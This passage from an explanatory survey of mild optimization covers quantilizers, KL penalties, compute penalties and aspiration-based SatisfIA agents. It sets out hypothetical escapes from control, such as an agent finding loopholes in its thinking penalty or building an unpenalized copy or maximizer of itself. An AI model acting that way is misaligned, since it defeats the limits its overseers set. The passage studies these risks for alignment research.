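The base policy also has a different role. For a bounded agent, the most efficient base policy is its own average behavior, which changes as the agent learns. Mild optimization needs a base policy that people have reason to trust and that doesn't shift with the agent's behavior.

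Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, treat the KL penalty explicitly as a limit on capability. They define catastrophe as performance below a chosen safety threshold, which is no higher than what an agent could achieve without any knowledge of its environment. A highly capable agent that maximizes a fixed proxy can stay above the threshold only if the proxy contains enough information about the true reward. The minimum is

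(1/p_att) × KL( Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(v) )

where Bern(x) is a yes-or-no distribution with probability x of yes, V† is the safety threshold, and v is close to the value of optimizing an unrelated goal. The attainability p_att is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. With V† = 0.5, v = 0.001 and p_att equal to one in a million, the designer needs about 4 million bits.

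The formula assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of others. People's judgments generalize from one outcome to another, so the formula probably overstates the difficulty. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes with equal value, and argue that the requirement can still be enormous.

Their other result, which they call Goldilocks' law, is more encouraging. Under a mild condition, for any limit on information there is a proxy and a KL penalty with which the agent does better than it could without knowledge of its environment. The agent must optimize enough to benefit from the proxy, but not so much that it leads to catastrophe. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right penalty, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that constraining an agent gives up value that a more capable one could provide.

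### Could the cost of thinking keep an agent mild?

If an agent optimizes more mildly when thinking takes more resources, designers could deliberately increase the resources that thinking takes. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* (Kinniment, 2022) illustrates this with a machine that prints tickets, each with a random value between 0 and 1. The player pays c for each ticket and cashes in the best one at the end. If the best ticket so far is worth x, another ticket improves it by (1−x)²/2 on average, so the player should stop once x exceeds 1 − √(2c). At a cost of 0.02 per ticket, the player accepts anything above 0.8 and needs about five tickets. At 0.0002, the player holds out for 0.98 and needs about 50.

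An agent penalized for computing would likewise accept the first plan that is good enough. It still maximizes expected utility, with the penalty included, so it may have no reason to turn itself into a different kind of agent. It may even switch itself off when further thinking would gain less than the penalty for it.

Nobody knows how to define a penalty on thinking that has no loopholes. A commenter on the post objects that the agent could build a copy of itself without the penalty. Kinniment accepts that any practical penalty will have such loopholes, but replies that the penalty can make the agent less likely to find them, because a brief search is less likely to uncover a loophole than an exhaustive one.

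This protection weakens over time. If the agent has a 0.1% chance of escaping at each step, it has a 63% chance of escaping within 1,000 steps. Kinniment also warns that escape could be sudden, because an agent that evades part of the penalty can then think more and find further loopholes.

A related objection, made on LessWrong, is that a lazy but intelligent agent may build a powerful optimizer because doing so saves effort. This seems decisive against relying on a computing penalty alone, since delegation is an obvious idea and a short search is likely to consider obvious ideas first. A quantilizer is safer here if its base policy rarely delegates to a maximizer, because it can make delegation at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the base policy. But if the base policy copies engineers who routinely build optimizing software, this limit may not help much.

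### A few bits of choice

One objection to quantilizers is that they closely resemble maximizers that can output only a few bits, so if such a maximizer is still dangerous, a quantilizer is too. Picking from the best fraction q = 2⁻ⁿ of plans takes about n bits of selection, or about 3.3 bits for q = 0.1. Suppose the base distribution favors plans with short descriptions. Any plan describable in n bits then has a base probability of very roughly 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantilizer with a slightly smaller q does at least as well as the best such plan. Conversely, a maximizer could choose from a fixed list of plans drawn at random from the base distribution. The first few times 2ⁿ plans on the list almost certainly include one in the best fraction 2⁻ⁿ, and naming its position takes about n bits.

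By this argument, a maximizer and a quantilizer achieve similar scores, but their risks can still differ. A maximizer always takes the same plan in the same situation, so a single hidden flaw in that plan affects every run. A quantilizer chooses at random among many plans, and its expected hidden cost is bounded. A maximizer has a comparable bound if its list of plans is a fresh random sample from the base policy, because it then keeps the best of n draws.

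The risk also depends on the base policy. A short program can describe "build a maximizer", so a distribution over short programs may give that plan substantial probability, while a distribution over what careful people do may give it almost none. A few bits of selection can be dangerous with the first distribution but may be acceptable with the second. The objection is therefore strong against quantilizing over arbitrary programs, and against base policies that learn to imitate people but keep some probability on such programs.

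### Choosing the degree of optimization on safety grounds

Several projects have tried to derive the amount of softness from the reliability of the goal. The *AISC team report*, written by a 2023 AI Safety Camp team that studied soft optimization, examines when maximizing expected utility is the wrong procedure. If an agent has correct beliefs about the errors in its proxy, maximizing expected utility is right, because the agent discounts suspiciously high scores. In one of the team's examples, some actions have much noisier scores than others, and true values lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The expected true value rises with the score at first, then falls back toward zero for extreme scores, so a well-informed agent would choose an action with a moderate score.

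Real agents don't have such accurate beliefs, and an agent that maximizes under mistaken beliefs is again subject to Goodhart's law. The team therefore saw soft optimization as a hedge against errors in the agent's beliefs about its proxy. They had not yet tested this empirically when they published.

They also noted that stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, is a soft optimizer if its step size stays constant. The weights settle into a random distribution around a minimum, and larger steps widen that distribution. But this softness applies to the network's weights, and a network with slightly random weights can still optimize hard for its goal.

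*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023) proposes measuring how reliable the proxy is and setting q accordingly. Carey's guarantee shows how this could work in the three-action example. If the hidden part of the reward is never positive and averages −k under the base policy, the best q is 0.01 for k below 0.02, 0.1 for k between 0.02 and 0.12, and 1 for larger k. If action 3 is really worth −3 instead of 3, k is 0.06 and the best q is 0.1. The designer can choose q without knowing which action is flawed, but needs a sound estimate of k, which is hard to get if the worst failures are too rare to appear in tests.

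KL control could supply algorithms for mild optimization. Kolb describes quantilization as a form of control as inference in *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a later project proposal for the same camp. The agent conditions on its total reward exceeding a threshold b, instead of on the usual success event, whose probability is proportional to exp(reward/λ). A smooth version replaces the sharp threshold with an S-shaped curve. If b is very high, this becomes the usual exponential tilt, and if the curve is very steep, it becomes a quantilizer. The agent could run soft Q-learning with a reward that levels off near b.

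Random outcomes cause a problem here too, in a different form. In the earlier gamble, the agent chooses between a certain 2 and a 1% chance of 10. Conditioning on a total above 5 makes it always gamble, while conditioning on a total above 1 makes it almost always take the certain 2. Kolb suggests holding the dynamics fixed, as soft Q-learning does, but notes that quantilizing would ideally require further changes.

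In SatisfIA, a project that Jobst Heitzig presented in 2023, agents don't maximize the task reward but try to make its expected total equal a target, called an aspiration. An ordinary satisficer may exceed its threshold, whereas these agents try to hit the target exactly. If apples come in packs of three and the aspiration is five, the agent buys one pack with probability 1/3 and two packs with probability 2/3.

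For longer tasks, the agent first calculates the highest and lowest expected totals it could achieve from each state. If the aspiration lies between them, it finds one action that would tend to fall short and another that would tend to overshoot, and randomizes between them in the right proportion. It then sets a suitable aspiration for the next state. The SatisfIA team proved that this method achieves the aspiration on average if the agent's model of the world is correct.

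An agent can meet a target on average and still be dangerous. If asked to restore the preindustrial global temperature, it could randomize between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. An aspiration is useful because many policies usually meet it, so the designer can choose among them by other criteria, such as how much they change the world. The team rules out maximizing functions of the state of the world but might allow an agent to maximize entropy or minimize free energy within constraints, since these depend on how the agent chooses.

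In the three-action example, an aspiration of 1.2 allows every policy from (0, 0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0, 0.4). These include the quantilizer, the order-2 policy and the tilt at λ = 0.72. A designer who wants the agent to stay close to the base policy on average would choose the tilt, and one who wants to avoid making any action much more common would choose the quantilizer. The aspiration sets how much reward to seek, but the designer still has to decide which kind of departure from the base policy is dangerous.
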